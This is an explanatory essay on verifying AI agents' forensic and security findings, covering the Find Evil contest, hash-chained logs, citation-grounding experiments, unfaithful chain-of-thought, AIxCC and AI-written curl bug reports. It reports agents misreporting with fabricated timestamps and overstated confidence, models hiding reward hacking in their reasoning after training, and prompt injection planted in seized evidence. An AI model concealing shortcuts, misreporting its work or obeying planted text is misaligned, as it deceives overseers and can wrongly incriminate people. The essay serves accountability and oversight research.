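The computing records need not take up much space. Cankaya suggests that the provider can keep a hash of one intermediate result from late in the calculation, because any earlier difference would almost certainly change the hash. An examiner who reruns the model and gets the same hash has checked the whole calculation up to that point.

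Even without any of these records, the employee's examiner in the 02:14 case can search the server logs with another tool long after the model is gone, if the company has kept the logs and its agent never had the chance to alter them.

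## Find Evil: forensic agents that must prove each finding

The expert in *Weber* could not recall what he had asked Copilot or where its answer came from. In 2026 the SANS Institute ran a contest, Find Evil, for AI agents that investigate computer break-ins and keep the kind of record he lacked. Every finding had to be traceable to a particular file, log entry or position in a file. The winners' code and some of their reports are public, so outsiders can see what the requirement prevents. It can stop an agent from citing nonexistent evidence, but the first-placed agent's reports contain unsupported dates and a contradiction that its checks missed.

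### From a stage demonstration to a contest

At the 2026 RSA Conference, a security industry event, SANS chief AI officer Rob T. Lee, whose team had reviewed Cybercheck's reports, typed "find evil" into an AI agent connected to a compromised computer. According to SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), the agent returned an analysis of the C drive 14 minutes and 27 seconds later, and the same work would take a week or longer by hand. Other SANS Institute sources estimate the manual work at one day (*The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone*) or three days (a talk summary). The agent was much faster by any of these estimates, but that doesn't show its analysis was accurate. When the SANS Institute (2026) launched the Find Evil! contest, it admitted that the prototype "hallucinates more than the team would like".

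That prototype, Protocol SIFT, connects a language model to more than 200 programs on the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic software. Vobbili, one of the contestants, explains in *find-evil* that the prototype consists of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with written instructions, permission settings and five files that describe particular skills. The model chooses which programs to run and reads their output. The programs are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input.

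Even when a deterministic tool works correctly, the model can misread its output, which may run to 50,000 lines. Vobbili's examples include a wrong last number in an internet address and an ordinary Windows program reported as malware. The SANS Institute describes the AI in Protocol SIFT as a workflow assistant and leaves interpretation and reporting to the human investigator. Lee had promised more in *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, which presented it as a way to deliver "court-admissible evidence".

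The contest ran from 15 April to 15 June 2026. It drew 4,413 entrants and 291 submissions, of which 123 met the requirements for judging. Each agent had to correct its own errors without human help, trace every finding to its source, and produce a structured account instead of a raw log. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 for each finalist.

In the first round, the judges ran the agents on real case data and gave no credit for documentation. In the second, they tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation. In the third, they reran the finalists on evidence the teams had never seen. They also traced findings back to the raw data, which matters more to a second party than the rerun does.

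SANS had an interest in the outcome. It organised the contest, is adding the two top entries to its own workstation, and employs the runner-up in one of its programmes. The winners' published code and reports are therefore better evidence than the judges' praise.

### One finding, step by step

Caleb Evans, an AI engineer with no background in security, wrote the winning entry, Mulder. It is a harness, the code around a language model that decides which tools the model may use and which outputs to accept. Mulder's *Digital Forensic Investigation Report* (2026) concerns a practice case in which outsiders tried to guess the passwords of a computer at a fictional company, Stark Research Labs. One finding was that the computer's Remote Desktop service, which lets people log in over a network, was open to the internet. Mulder reached it as follows:

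1. It worked from read-only copies of the evidence, a 22.1-gigabyte disk image and a 5.3-gigabyte memory image, and computed a hash of each file.
2. The model requested data through typed tool calls, which accept only certain kinds of input, such as a file path or a number. It had no command line, so it could not type a command that deletes a file.
3. An ordinary program extracted settings from the Windows registry, the database in which Windows keeps its configuration. One setting showed that the computer accepted remote connections. Mulder stored the output in a searchable database with a hash.
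4. The model searched that database. Mulder gave each search an identifier, such as tc_39d84e8c, and added it to a log.
5. The model submitted its claim with three of these identifiers.
6. Ordinary code looked up the identifiers in the log and accepted the claim. If one had not existed, the code would have rejected it.

Part of the finding is well supported, because the memory image contained connections from Germany, the Netherlands and Costa Rica. But the finding's title also includes the claim that the service had no access restrictions. Mulder found none on the computer, though a router elsewhere could have been blocking some addresses. A second party who follows the references can accept that the connections existed and contest the claim about restrictions. In the 02:14 case, the employee's examiner could similarly open the log search behind the accusation and check whether the backup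 program appears in it.

Step 6 checks only that a tool call took place. An agent could cite a real list of running programs and misstate what one row contained. Vobbili later rebuilt the contest entry as witness, which also checks the content. It splits the tools' output into records with named fields and hashes them. The model must tie each claim to a record, a field and a value. A short program without a language model then rereads the record and compares it with the claim. In one test case, process 1332 started process 3720. A claim that process 1233 started it fails, even though the claim cites the right record.

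Following the references still takes time. SANS reports one Mulder run with 773 logged tool calls, and Mulder's documentation describes another with 1,508 calls on the same amount of evidence. At two minutes a call, checking all 773 calls in the first run would take about 26 hours.

### What a hash chain can show

SANS lists an audit chain among the features of the winning harnesses. Mulder's documentation describes its log as append-only, meaning the program adds entries but never changes them. A person could still open the log file in an editor and change it. In a hash-chained log, such as the one in witness, each entry's hash depends on the one before, so an edit can be detected.

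Real logs use hashes such as SHA-256, but a toy version with two digits works in the same way. To get each new hash, multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits. Suppose the agent in the 02:14 case recorded three searches, and the company later changed the second result from 2 to 0 to hide the backup program:

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
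|---|---|---|
| 1. Log lines around 02:14: 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Lines from the backup program: 2, changed to 0 | 12 × 3 + 2 = 38 | 12 × 3 + 0 = 36 |
| 3. Lines naming the employee's account: 5 | 38 × 3 + 5 = 119, so 19 | 36 × 3 + 5 = 113, so 13 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain gets 36 for the second entry, where the log still has 38. If the company replaces the 38 with 36, the third entry no longer matches. But if it also replaces all the later hashes, the chain is consistent again, and only somebody who kept the original final hash, 19, can detect the change. The company should give the employee's side that hash too, as soon as the run ends.

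Deleting entries from the end of a chain is even easier. If the company deletes the third entry, the remaining hashes, 12 and 38, are still correct. Vobbili found this weakness while testing witness, and its reports now record the state of the chain when they were issued, so a reader with an old report can detect a later deletion.

Another approach is to compute hashes with a secret key. One Find Evil judge praised an entry that kept such a key away from the agent so the agent could not forge an approval. The key does not protect the employee from the company, which holds it.

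A hash chain also can't show that its first entry was true. If the server's clock was an hour fast, the 12 lines come from the wrong hour, but the log still verifies. So would a log that the company started after deleting an earlier run. A reader can at least see which searches are missing from the log they receive. If no entry mentions the backup schedule, the employee can argue that nobody checked it.

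Witness can also rebuild a case from the saved tool outputs. It rereads them, runs every accepted and rejected claim through the same checks, and compares the final hashes. It does this without querying the model again, so a second party can rebuild the case even if the model is no longer available. The rebuild confirms how the checks treated the model's claims, but not whether those were the right claims to make.

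### Built-in critics

Several winners tried to catch mistakes by testing their conclusions before reporting them. The second-place agent, TRUDI, received an incident briefing containing planted false clues. It searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing at its 54th tool call.

This test is useful because investigators usually start with a suspicion, which can sway human examiners too. A false briefing shows whether an agent will confirm whatever it has been told. But one success does not show how often TRUDI would resist a false briefing, and an empty search can also mean that the agent looked in the wrong place. Witness therefore treats a claim as "unavailable" if nobody has run the tool that could disprove it, and does not accept the claim until somebody does.

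Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, has a component called the Skeptic that reruns tools to try to refute the agent's findings. In an earlier run, the system had confirmed a claim that a computer contained a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence), but it withdrew the claim during an independent rerun. The judge who reported this attributed the error to a "symbol artifact". Memory-analysis tools rely on a file of symbols that describes how an operating system arranges its data, and the wrong file can presumably make ordinary data look suspicious.

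The withdrawal counts in the Skeptic's favour, but an organisation that ran the agent only once might have acted on the false claim. Rerunning a tool repeats any bug in it, so the Skeptic is more useful when it changes the tool or the settings.

Mulder has a separate challenge phase that looks for other explanations and for tools that it should have run but didn't. Its report on Szechuan, a practice case about a break-in at a company's main server and a desktop computer, shows both the value and the limits of this phase. A scan of the desktop's memory matched patterns from Skeleton Key, malware that lets an intruder log in to any account with one master password. Mulder then found that most of the matching text belonged to ordinary Windows files, and that the most distinctive piece also appeared in the antivirus program's list of threats, so it downgraded the finding from "confirmed" to "inference".

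Mulder also justified the downgrade by noting that the intruder tried to guess the server's Administrator password at 03:21, which would have been unnecessary with a master password. But the same reasoning undermines the report's main story, in which the intruder stole passwords from the desktop and logged in to the server as Administrator at 22:42 the previous evening. Somebody who could already log in as Administrator had little reason to guess the password more than four hours later. Mulder did not apply the argument to this story, and rated it "critical" and "confirmed".

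A human analyst who writes as g4rud4 worked on the same case and reached a different sequence of events. In that account, the intruder got into the server at 03:21 and the desktop about seven minutes later. The logins at 22:42 would then need another explanation, perhaps ordinary work by the company's staff.

The two accounts also disagree about whether the intruder stole data. g4rud4 found from a Windows journal of file changes that somebody had created and then deleted ZIP files on both machines, and took this as a sign of theft. CyberDefenders' *Szechuan Sauce Lab*, a training exercise, also presents the case as a theft of data. Mulder found no evidence of theft and reported that there were no suspicious archive files. Its report does not list that journal among the disk artifacts, although Mulder has a tool for reading it and the challenge phase is supposed to catch such gaps.

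A critic built on the same model as the investigator may share its assumptions, and in this case it tested a side issue well but did not challenge the main account. Mulder's operator can assign different models to different roles, which might help, though two models can also make the same mistake. Unlike a debate before a judge, the argument takes place inside one side's software, so a second party needs to be able to add its own objections.

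### How well the winners performed

The published results measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the agents. One judge ran Mulder on a test disk image, and it identified 119 of 143 artifacts of compromise (83 per cent), which are traces left by an intruder. A company removing an intruder may worry most about the 24 artifacts that Mulder missed. The figure does not show how many false findings Mulder also produced, which would worry the accused employee in the 02:14 case.

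The fourth-placed agent, also called FindEvil, detected 98.6 per cent of 552 attacks in a test. This too is a detection rate, which does not count false alarms, so an agent that reported an attack on every computer would score 100 per cent.

Protocol SIFT++ scored perfectly on M57, a public practice case with an answer key. Everything it reported was correct, and it missed nothing in the key. Because the key is public, anyone can check the score, but the developers could also have tuned the agent to the case, or the model could have seen the answers in training. The third round of judging was designed to avoid this problem by using unseen evidence.

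The judges also found that teams which documented their own failures did better than those claiming perfect accuracy. Evans, for example, has published every run of a later test of Mulder, including the logs and scorecards. The test uses a NIST practice case about leaked company data, with an answer key of 20 items. He ran each of three models three times:

| Model | Exact fact stated | At least related evidence found | Claims contradicted by the key |
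|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 95% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 90% | 20% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 75% | 20% |

These are median scores. Kimi K3 ranged from 35 to 50 per cent on exact facts, so a second run could score noticeably higher or lower than the first. Newer models may do better than any of the three. All the runs used the same evidence, instructions and tools, and all produced some false claims.

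### Whether fabrication has been ruled out

SANS's press release reports that almost every finalist blocked attempts to alter the evidence. It then describes fabrication as "effectively ruled out", and the results page calls this a "solved-problem milestone". However, an agent that cannot change a disk can still make false claims about its contents.

Mulder's documentation makes the narrower claim that nobody can submit a finding with a made-up citation. This is believable, because code can easily check whether an identifier exists. But the check can accept a poor citation. One finding in the Stark Research Labs report cites two tool calls, one of them to get_findings. Judging by its name, this tool returns the agent's own earlier findings, so the agent was partly citing itself.

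The checks can also miss unsupported timestamps. In the Szechuan report, four findings come from scans of the desktop's memory, and all four carry the time 22:42:14, the second of the first suspicious login. A scan of a memory image can show what was in memory when the image was captured, but not when it got there. The agent seems to have copied the time from the login. Mulder is supposed to remove timestamps that appear fabricated, but these remained, and they make it look as though the intruder stole the passwords before breaking into the server.

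One of those four findings, about the stolen passwords, is labeled "confirmed". The report defines "confirmed" as supported by two or more independent sources, but the finding lists only one, the memory scan.

The other report contradicts itself about one user's last login on an old Windows installation, dating it to 20 October 2020 and, in the next paragraph, to 1 November. Login times matter in that case because Mulder relied mainly on those from the current installation to conclude that nobody had broken in. The security log for the day of the attack was missing. Mulder rightly reported the gap prominently, but still called the conclusion definitive. The conclusion may well be right, but a second party could reasonably ask for a weaker word than "definitive".

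A careful reader can find all of these problems without examining a disk, which is an advantage over Cybercheck's reports. Mulder's reports list times, sources and tool calls, so a second party can compare these details with each other and then with the evidence. Measuring how often a genuine citation fails to support its claim would require a controlled experiment.

### The cost of stricter checks

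Witness would catch some of these errors, because it compares values as well as identifiers. It also checks for wrong conclusions drawn from correct quotations. For each type of finding, the developer specifies in advance what evidence would disprove it. In one test, Witness rejected a claim that a computer had contacted an intruder's external server. The connection was real, but the server's address belongs to a range reserved for private networks, so the server could not have been external.

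Vobbili tested these checks on 1,083 prepared claims, of which the evidence supported 519. Witness accepted all 519 and rejected the other 564. The claims came from only two computers and repeated 29 patterns of correct and incorrect analysis, which limits what the perfect score shows. The test also did not measure an agent's ability to investigate.

Strict rules can also exclude correct findings. On one of the two computers, witness rejected the address of the intruder's actual server because the name appeared in the memory image with nothing connecting it to a program that had run. Vobbili's original contest entry had reported that server as confirmed. But witness also decoded a hidden command and found another suspicious address that the earlier entry had missed.

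Whether the rejection was right depends on how people will use the report. A team trying to contain an attack would want to know about the server even without proof, and could block it as a precaution. In a disciplinary case, an unsupported link should stay out of the findings. Witness keeps its rejected claims and the reasons for rejecting them, so a second party can read both. In the 02:14 case, a rejected claim about the backup program could be the most useful information in the file.

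### Evidence from an adversary

The user of a seized computer may have written some of its contents to mislead the examiner. Breitinger and colleagues showed in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) that text planted on a seized device can change the conclusion an AI examiner reports. Vobbili's tests for witness include 120 hostile cases, and writing them exposed seven defects, which Vobbili fixed.

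A suspect could plant text on the device to try to hide something from the agent, or somebody else could plant it to try to incriminate the suspect, so either side may have reason to suspect tampering. The hash chain would still verify, because nobody would have altered the log. A second party who suspects planted text therefore needs a copy of the device and an examiner who can go through it without a language model.

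## Right answers without support: an experiment on agent logs

Some of the Find Evil agents reject a finding whose citation does not exist. But a citation helps a second party only if they can tell which record it refers to. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the saved logs of other AI agents and asked which records those agents had cited. The models usually gave a definite answer even when the logs did not contain that information. Many of these answers were correct, but nobody could have confirmed them from the logs.

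The missing piece is an evidence binding, a preserved link from a citation to the exact record it refers to. A finding is grounded if the evidence given to the reader supports it, which is a stricter test than whether the finding is true.

### One payment and three questions

The logs came from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents carry out tasks at a simulated bank. Before each action, the agent had to write a short explanation and list the inputs it relied on, using labels such as "in-3". In half of the 96 runs, an attacker had tried to plant instructions in the documents the agent read. A fixed rule selected one action and one value, such as an account number, from each of the 64 runs that contained something suitable, whether or not an attack had worked.

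In one of these cases, an agent opened a file containing a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The log stores the contents of the bill at the address act-01.result. As the basis for the payment, the agent listed in-3. An investigator might ask:

- whether the account number appeared in the user's own request
- which earlier records from outside sources contained it
- which of those records the agent cited

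The models saw the log and the agent's explanation but not the user's request, so the right answer about the request was that the evidence was insufficient. The log does show where the account number came from, since the bill is the only earlier record that contains it. It is less clear what the citation in-3 refers to, because it could be the label for another input, although the bill is the natural reading. Yun and colleagues therefore tested the models with and without the table that links labels to records, keeping the log and the explanation the same. The table included a row that linked in-3 to act-01.result.

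They define the answers to the last two questions as sets. For a value *s* and an action *a*:

H(*s*, *a*) = { address of *e* : *e* is an outside record from before *a*, and *s* occurs in *e* }

J(*s*, *a*) = H(*s*, *a*) ∩ { *m*(*b*) : *b* is a label the agent cited for *a* }

H is the set of places where the value appeared before the action. The table *m* turns a label into an address, and ∩ keeps only the addresses found in both sets. J therefore contains the records that hold the value and that the agent cited. In the example, H contains only act-01.result, and *m*(in-3) is act-01.result, so J contains the bill. If in-3 had been the label for the user's request, J would have been empty.

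Of the 64 cases, 28 needed the table. In the other 36, either no earlier record contained the value, so J was empty whatever the labels meant, or the agent never listed its inputs, so the right answer was that the list was missing.

### Supported answers and lucky ones

The researchers scored each answer in two ways. Agreement with the full record measures whether the answer is true, judged against everything the researchers had saved, including what they withheld from the models. Grounded correctness measures whether the supplied evidence justifies the answer. When that evidence is insufficient, a model that declines to decide gets full marks for a justified abstention.

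Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models, answered that the agent had cited the bill, both with and without the table. The answer was true both times, but only the second was grounded. The other model was GPT-5.6 Luna, from OpenAI. Their answers about citations in the 28 cases that needed the table were as follows:

| Model | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but true |
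|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| Luna | withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

Luna's two remaining answers with the table were wrong in some other way, such as leaving out a record.

Without the table, Sonnet still found every earlier location of the value in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat a likely link as a recorded one.

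Counting only true answers would have hidden most of the table's benefit. Across all 64 cases, supplying the table raised Sonnet's true answers about citations only from 46 to 49, but raised its grounded answers from 26 to 49. Luna's true answers rose from 43 to 49, and its grounded answers from 38 to 49.

Such guesses are useful as leads, since 22 of the 26 answers were true. But an investigator who assumes that every citation fits will miss any that don't. The guesses are often right because agents usually cite the record that contains the value, as they did in 24 of the 28 cases. In the other four, the agent had cited none of the outside records containing the value. It might have relied on the user's request, or its citation might have been wrong, and an investigator would want to know which.

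Suppose that in the 02:14 case, the agent's report cites "source 3" for the claim that the employee copied the file, and the company exports the report without the list of sources. The employee's examiner would probably assume that source 3 is the server log. If it is actually an email from a manager who suspects the employee, the evidence for the accusation is much weaker than it appears.

### A simple program and two models that agree

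Yun and colleagues also wrote an ordinary program that searches for the value and looks up the labels. It gave the justified answer in all 64 cases in both conditions. With the table withheld, it made 36 definite findings and abstained 28 times. This is expected, since the program follows the rules the researchers used for scoring, but it means an investigator can check this kind of claim without a language model. A program can check which log entry a report cites, but it cannot judge whether the backup explanation in the 02:14 case is convincing.

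Even with a complete table, each language model still gave 15 ungrounded answers about citations. The researchers also replaced labels like in-3 with random strings, in case the original labels encouraged guessing. Without a table, this reduced Luna's unsupported answers in the 28 cases from 21 to 14, but Sonnet's stayed at 26.

Across both kinds of label, the models gave 58 wrong answers when given the table. In 21 they abstained although the evidence was sufficient, and in 26 they included a record that did not belong. All of those extra records were real, so a check that only confirms cited records exist would have accepted them.

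Asking a second model does not solve the problem. With the original labels and no table, Sonnet and Luna gave the same unsupported answer in 11 cases. All 11 answers were true, but neither model had seen the link, so their agreement added no support. When the models had the table, they shared no unsupported answers.

In an earlier comparison on the same 64 cases, the models first saw only the tool logs, which contained no citations, and both correctly declined every time to say what the agent had cited. When the researchers added the agents' explanations, but no table, Luna made 27 unsupported claims and Sonnet 28. Scores for finding the value also fell, from 60 to 55 out of 64 for Luna and from 64 to 63 for Sonnet.

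The experiment used one simulated bank and 13 tasks. With each task weighted equally, the table raised Luna's share of grounded answers by 14 percentage points and Sonnet's by 32, but Luna's interval runs from almost zero to 30. Both models answered once per condition with reasoning switched off, and newer models that reason first may abstain more often. No human investigators took part, and the researchers removed the table deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often investigators would make the same assumption or how often real systems lose the table.

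The practical advice depends less on these numbers. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping the user's request, the original tool calls and results in order, the agent's explanation and the table of labels. A system has to record the table during the run, because nobody can reliably rebuild it afterwards. They also recommend recording which version of the evidence a finding relied on, since a guess made from an incomplete export may become a supported finding once the missing table is found.

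### A claim of legal admissibility

Khatiwala and colleagues, whose system correctly extracted 40 of 42 items from a phone, did preserve a link of this kind, through an identifier that traces each item to its database row. They also claim that their method supports legal admissibility, based mainly on a score of 100 per cent for "chain-of-custody adherence" and on the ISO/IEC 27037 standard.

The score means only that every item kept its identifier and other details of its source, not that anyone recorded who had handled the evidence. The identifier also can't be used to detect tampering, because its hash covers the device, the file path and the database name, but not the contents. If somebody changed a message in row 42, the identifier would stay the same. Detecting the change would require a hash of the database itself. The standard covers the process only through preservation, and the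 model was used later, in the analysis.

The identifiers also cover only single items, not the connections between them. The system drew 72 connections, such as one between an email address and an app, and 68 were correct. One of the four incorrect connections linked the address CryptoWendyO@protonmail.com to Twitter. The model had inferred this link because the two appeared together, but no log supported it. A second party could trace the address to a real row and still find no record of the connection.

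Khatiwala and colleagues found these errors by comparing the connections with the published answers to a forensic contest, which a real investigation would not have. The model's own confidence scores were supposed to filter out speculation, but they did not remove these errors.

The identifiers make individual items easier to contest. But a court deciding on admissibility would also ask how reliably the method works, and the paper reports results from only one phone.

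### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, a technique called chain of thought. This text can describe a different process from the one that produced the answer. A company could still offer it to an accused employee as an account of how its agent reached the finding, because it appears to explain why a record mattered, while an evidence binding shows only which record the agent cited.

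*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one set of tests in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. The models usually adopted the suggestion, often when they would otherwise have answered differently, and then wrote a justification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

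The same can happen when nobody has planted anything. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It combined something like a memorised estimate, for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with a more exact calculation. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Models also make errors in their written steps and correct them without saying so. A model might calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct length, 13, a few lines later, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer.

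Barez and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, and several of the models are now old. They also expect written reasoning to be more accurate on hard problems, where the model needs the steps to reach an answer. An agent's analysis of a complicated log may therefore describe its process better than its explanation of a simple sum would, but a reader cannot easily tell which parts to believe.

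Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this difficulty. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. If a step raises that share, it helped to produce the answer. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. When it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, the share did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the share rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

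Other language models, given only the text, were poor at identifying the steps that mattered. Training them for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. A step with no measured effect isn't necessarily false or illogical, since the model might have reached the same answer from any point. The tests used small models and mostly covered mathematics.

In one of their smaller tests, which is closer to an investigation, Du and colleagues gave a model 100 descriptions of personal disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15 per cent did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95 per cent of the time. The model still wrote out its reasoning, but its answer was mostly settled before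 it began. If the company in the 02:14 case tells its agent whom it suspects, the agent's analysis may also have little effect on its conclusion.

### When training changes what a model writes

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (getting a good score without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

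During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The model left 11.2 per cent of its hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this was a small run and not part of any released model.

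Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The episode also means that if an agent's reasoning doesn't mention shortcuts, that is poor evidence that it took none. The employee's side would need to know how the developer trained the model, and only the developer can tell them.

The agent's reasoning is still worth requesting because it can lead to evidence that somebody can examine independently. If the agent wrote that a backup program might explain the entry but never checked, the employee's examiner can do so. The examiner can also compare the agent's claim to have verified the server's clock with the log of tool calls.

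### Changing the input instead

A better way to learn what drove a finding is to change the input and run the model again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) did this for thousands of unexpected answers. In one case, the model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random number. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic did not treat them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

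A complete investigation of this kind cost about one or two dollars, so the expense would rarely be an obstacle. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped another AI model predict which changes would matter any better than reading the conversation did. An expert who offers such a tool's output as proof of why an agent reached a finding should therefore have to support it with an experiment.

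The employee's examiner could ask the company to test its agent on copies of the logs in which the names of the employee's account and a colleague's are swapped throughout. The company would run the agent 30 times on the original logs and 30 times on the altered copies, with the same instructions. If the agent still blames the employee after the swap, the finding depends on something other than the log entries, perhaps a suspicion stated in the company's instructions. If it blames the colleague instead, the finding depends on the logs, but the agent may still have mistaken the backup program's activity for a person's.

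## Security flaws reported by AI: proofs that run and reports that do not

Rerunning an agent on altered logs can show what its finding depends on, but not whether the finding is true. A second party can often test a reported software flaw directly. If a program crashes whenever it opens a certain file, the finder can send that file to the program's maintainers, who can open it and check whether the program crashes. Security researchers call such a file, or a short script that has the same effect, a reproducer. It works because the flaw is still in the program, whereas a login or a payment happened once and left only records.

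A working reproducer makes most questions about the AI irrelevant. The maintainers don't need to know which model found the flaw, how many times the finder ran the model or whether its written reasoning was accurate, because the program crashes regardless. They also have the source code and usually know the program better than the finder does, so they are in a much stronger position to contest a finding than Corey Pickett or the sub-postmasters were.

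A reproducer that fails to trigger the reported flaw is harder to interpret than one that succeeds, because the maintainers may have a different version of the program or different build settings. A good report therefore names the version and settings the finder used.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, based its AI Cyber Challenge on tests of this kind. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, so they already knew where many of them were.

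A system scored by submitting an input that the organisers could run to trigger a flaw. It could then submit a patch, which had to stop that input from triggering the flaw without breaking the program's existing tests. Systems could also score by assessing flaw reports or by bundling related submissions. At the 2024 semifinal, DARPA used a public scoring algorithm and the organisers verified the results (DARPA, 2024).

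DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 planted flaws for the August 2025 final. The systems found 54 of them (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). Patching took 45 minutes on average, and each successful submission cost about $152 in computing and model fees.

DARPA's results page gives higher percentages, 86 per cent for flaws found and 68 per cent for flaws patched. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* explains the gap by counting 63 challenges instead of 70 flaws, since 54 found out of 63 is 86 per cent and 43 patched out of 63 is 68 per cent. DARPA's page describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but that share would be 43 out of 54, or 80 per cent.

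Less is known about wrong submissions. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system Buttercup came second, reported an accuracy above 90 per cent, which would mean that up to one submission in ten was wrong. In a contest, a computer handles most of the work of rejecting them.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. Three of those patches came without an input that triggered the flaw, so a maintainer would have to judge them by reading the code. Even with such an input, passing the tests does not prove that a patch is good. A patch that switched off the crashing feature would stop the crash, and only a test of that feature would show that it no longer worked.

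Maintainers of real projects have to make that judgement themselves, and the $152 does not include their time. After the final, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software, and tracked how the teams dealt with maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Invented crashes at curl

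curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the checking process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). Seven experienced maintainers were receiving three or four security reports a week. Assessing one took between a few hours and several days and usually involved more than one of them, though they could dismiss most reports quickly.

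Many reports in 2025 were plausible chatbot text that described no real flaw. Stenberg examines one of them in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report named a function that did not exist in curl and included an invented record of a debugging session, showing a crash and the contents of the processor's registers.

A pasted test record is only text, so a maintainer can't tell from it whether the program crashes. Searching the code to check that a function named in the report exists takes seconds. But if a false report names a real function, somebody has to read the surrounding code to work out whether the described fault could happen.

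curl paid rewards for genuine vulnerabilities, known as a bug bounty, so a doubtful report cost its sender almost nothing and might earn money. LWN describes what Stenberg tried before giving up on the bounty. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, though not enough, and the bounty ended in January 2026.

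If curl had refused all AI-assisted reports, it would have missed real findings. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. In one week of December 2025, curl received six reports, two of them clearly worthless and one describing a real problem. AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

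Engineers at Aisle, a security company, spent about a year running AI tools on curl's code. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits them with 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group had found in curl, and attributes this partly to the skilled people behind the tools. The engineers also wrote several dozen changes to curl's code, doing some of the work that a report usually leaves to the maintainers.

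### Accurate reports in larger numbers

The false reports soon stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that curl was confirming 15 to 16 per cent of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI tools became common. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

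By October, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg called them typically accurate but far too long. Many came with good reproducers, which had once been hard for reporters to write and now took "just a prompt or two".

Asking for a reproducer therefore filters out invented flaws well but no longer limits how many reports arrive. Better reports also take longer to assess, since a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance. In May, Willison (2026) quoted Stenberg as saying that more than one report was arriving each day and that his wife was concerned about his working hours. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, which Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, called the "curl summer of bliss". For several days in October, about ten new reports arrived each day (*[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*).

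On 26 October, curl began handling reports of low or medium severity in public. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that reporters now post them on the project's issue tracker, where anyone can examine the claims or help with the fixes. Reports of high or critical severity stay private until a fix is ready. Attackers can also read the public reports, which gives them slightly longer to use a flaw before users update.

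curl's other rules reflect the same shortage of time. The policy published by curl offers no rewards and asks reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text. The project also publishes every report once it has dealt with it, including the invalid ones, so outsiders can check how it reached its decisions.

### Forty-five findings with reproducers

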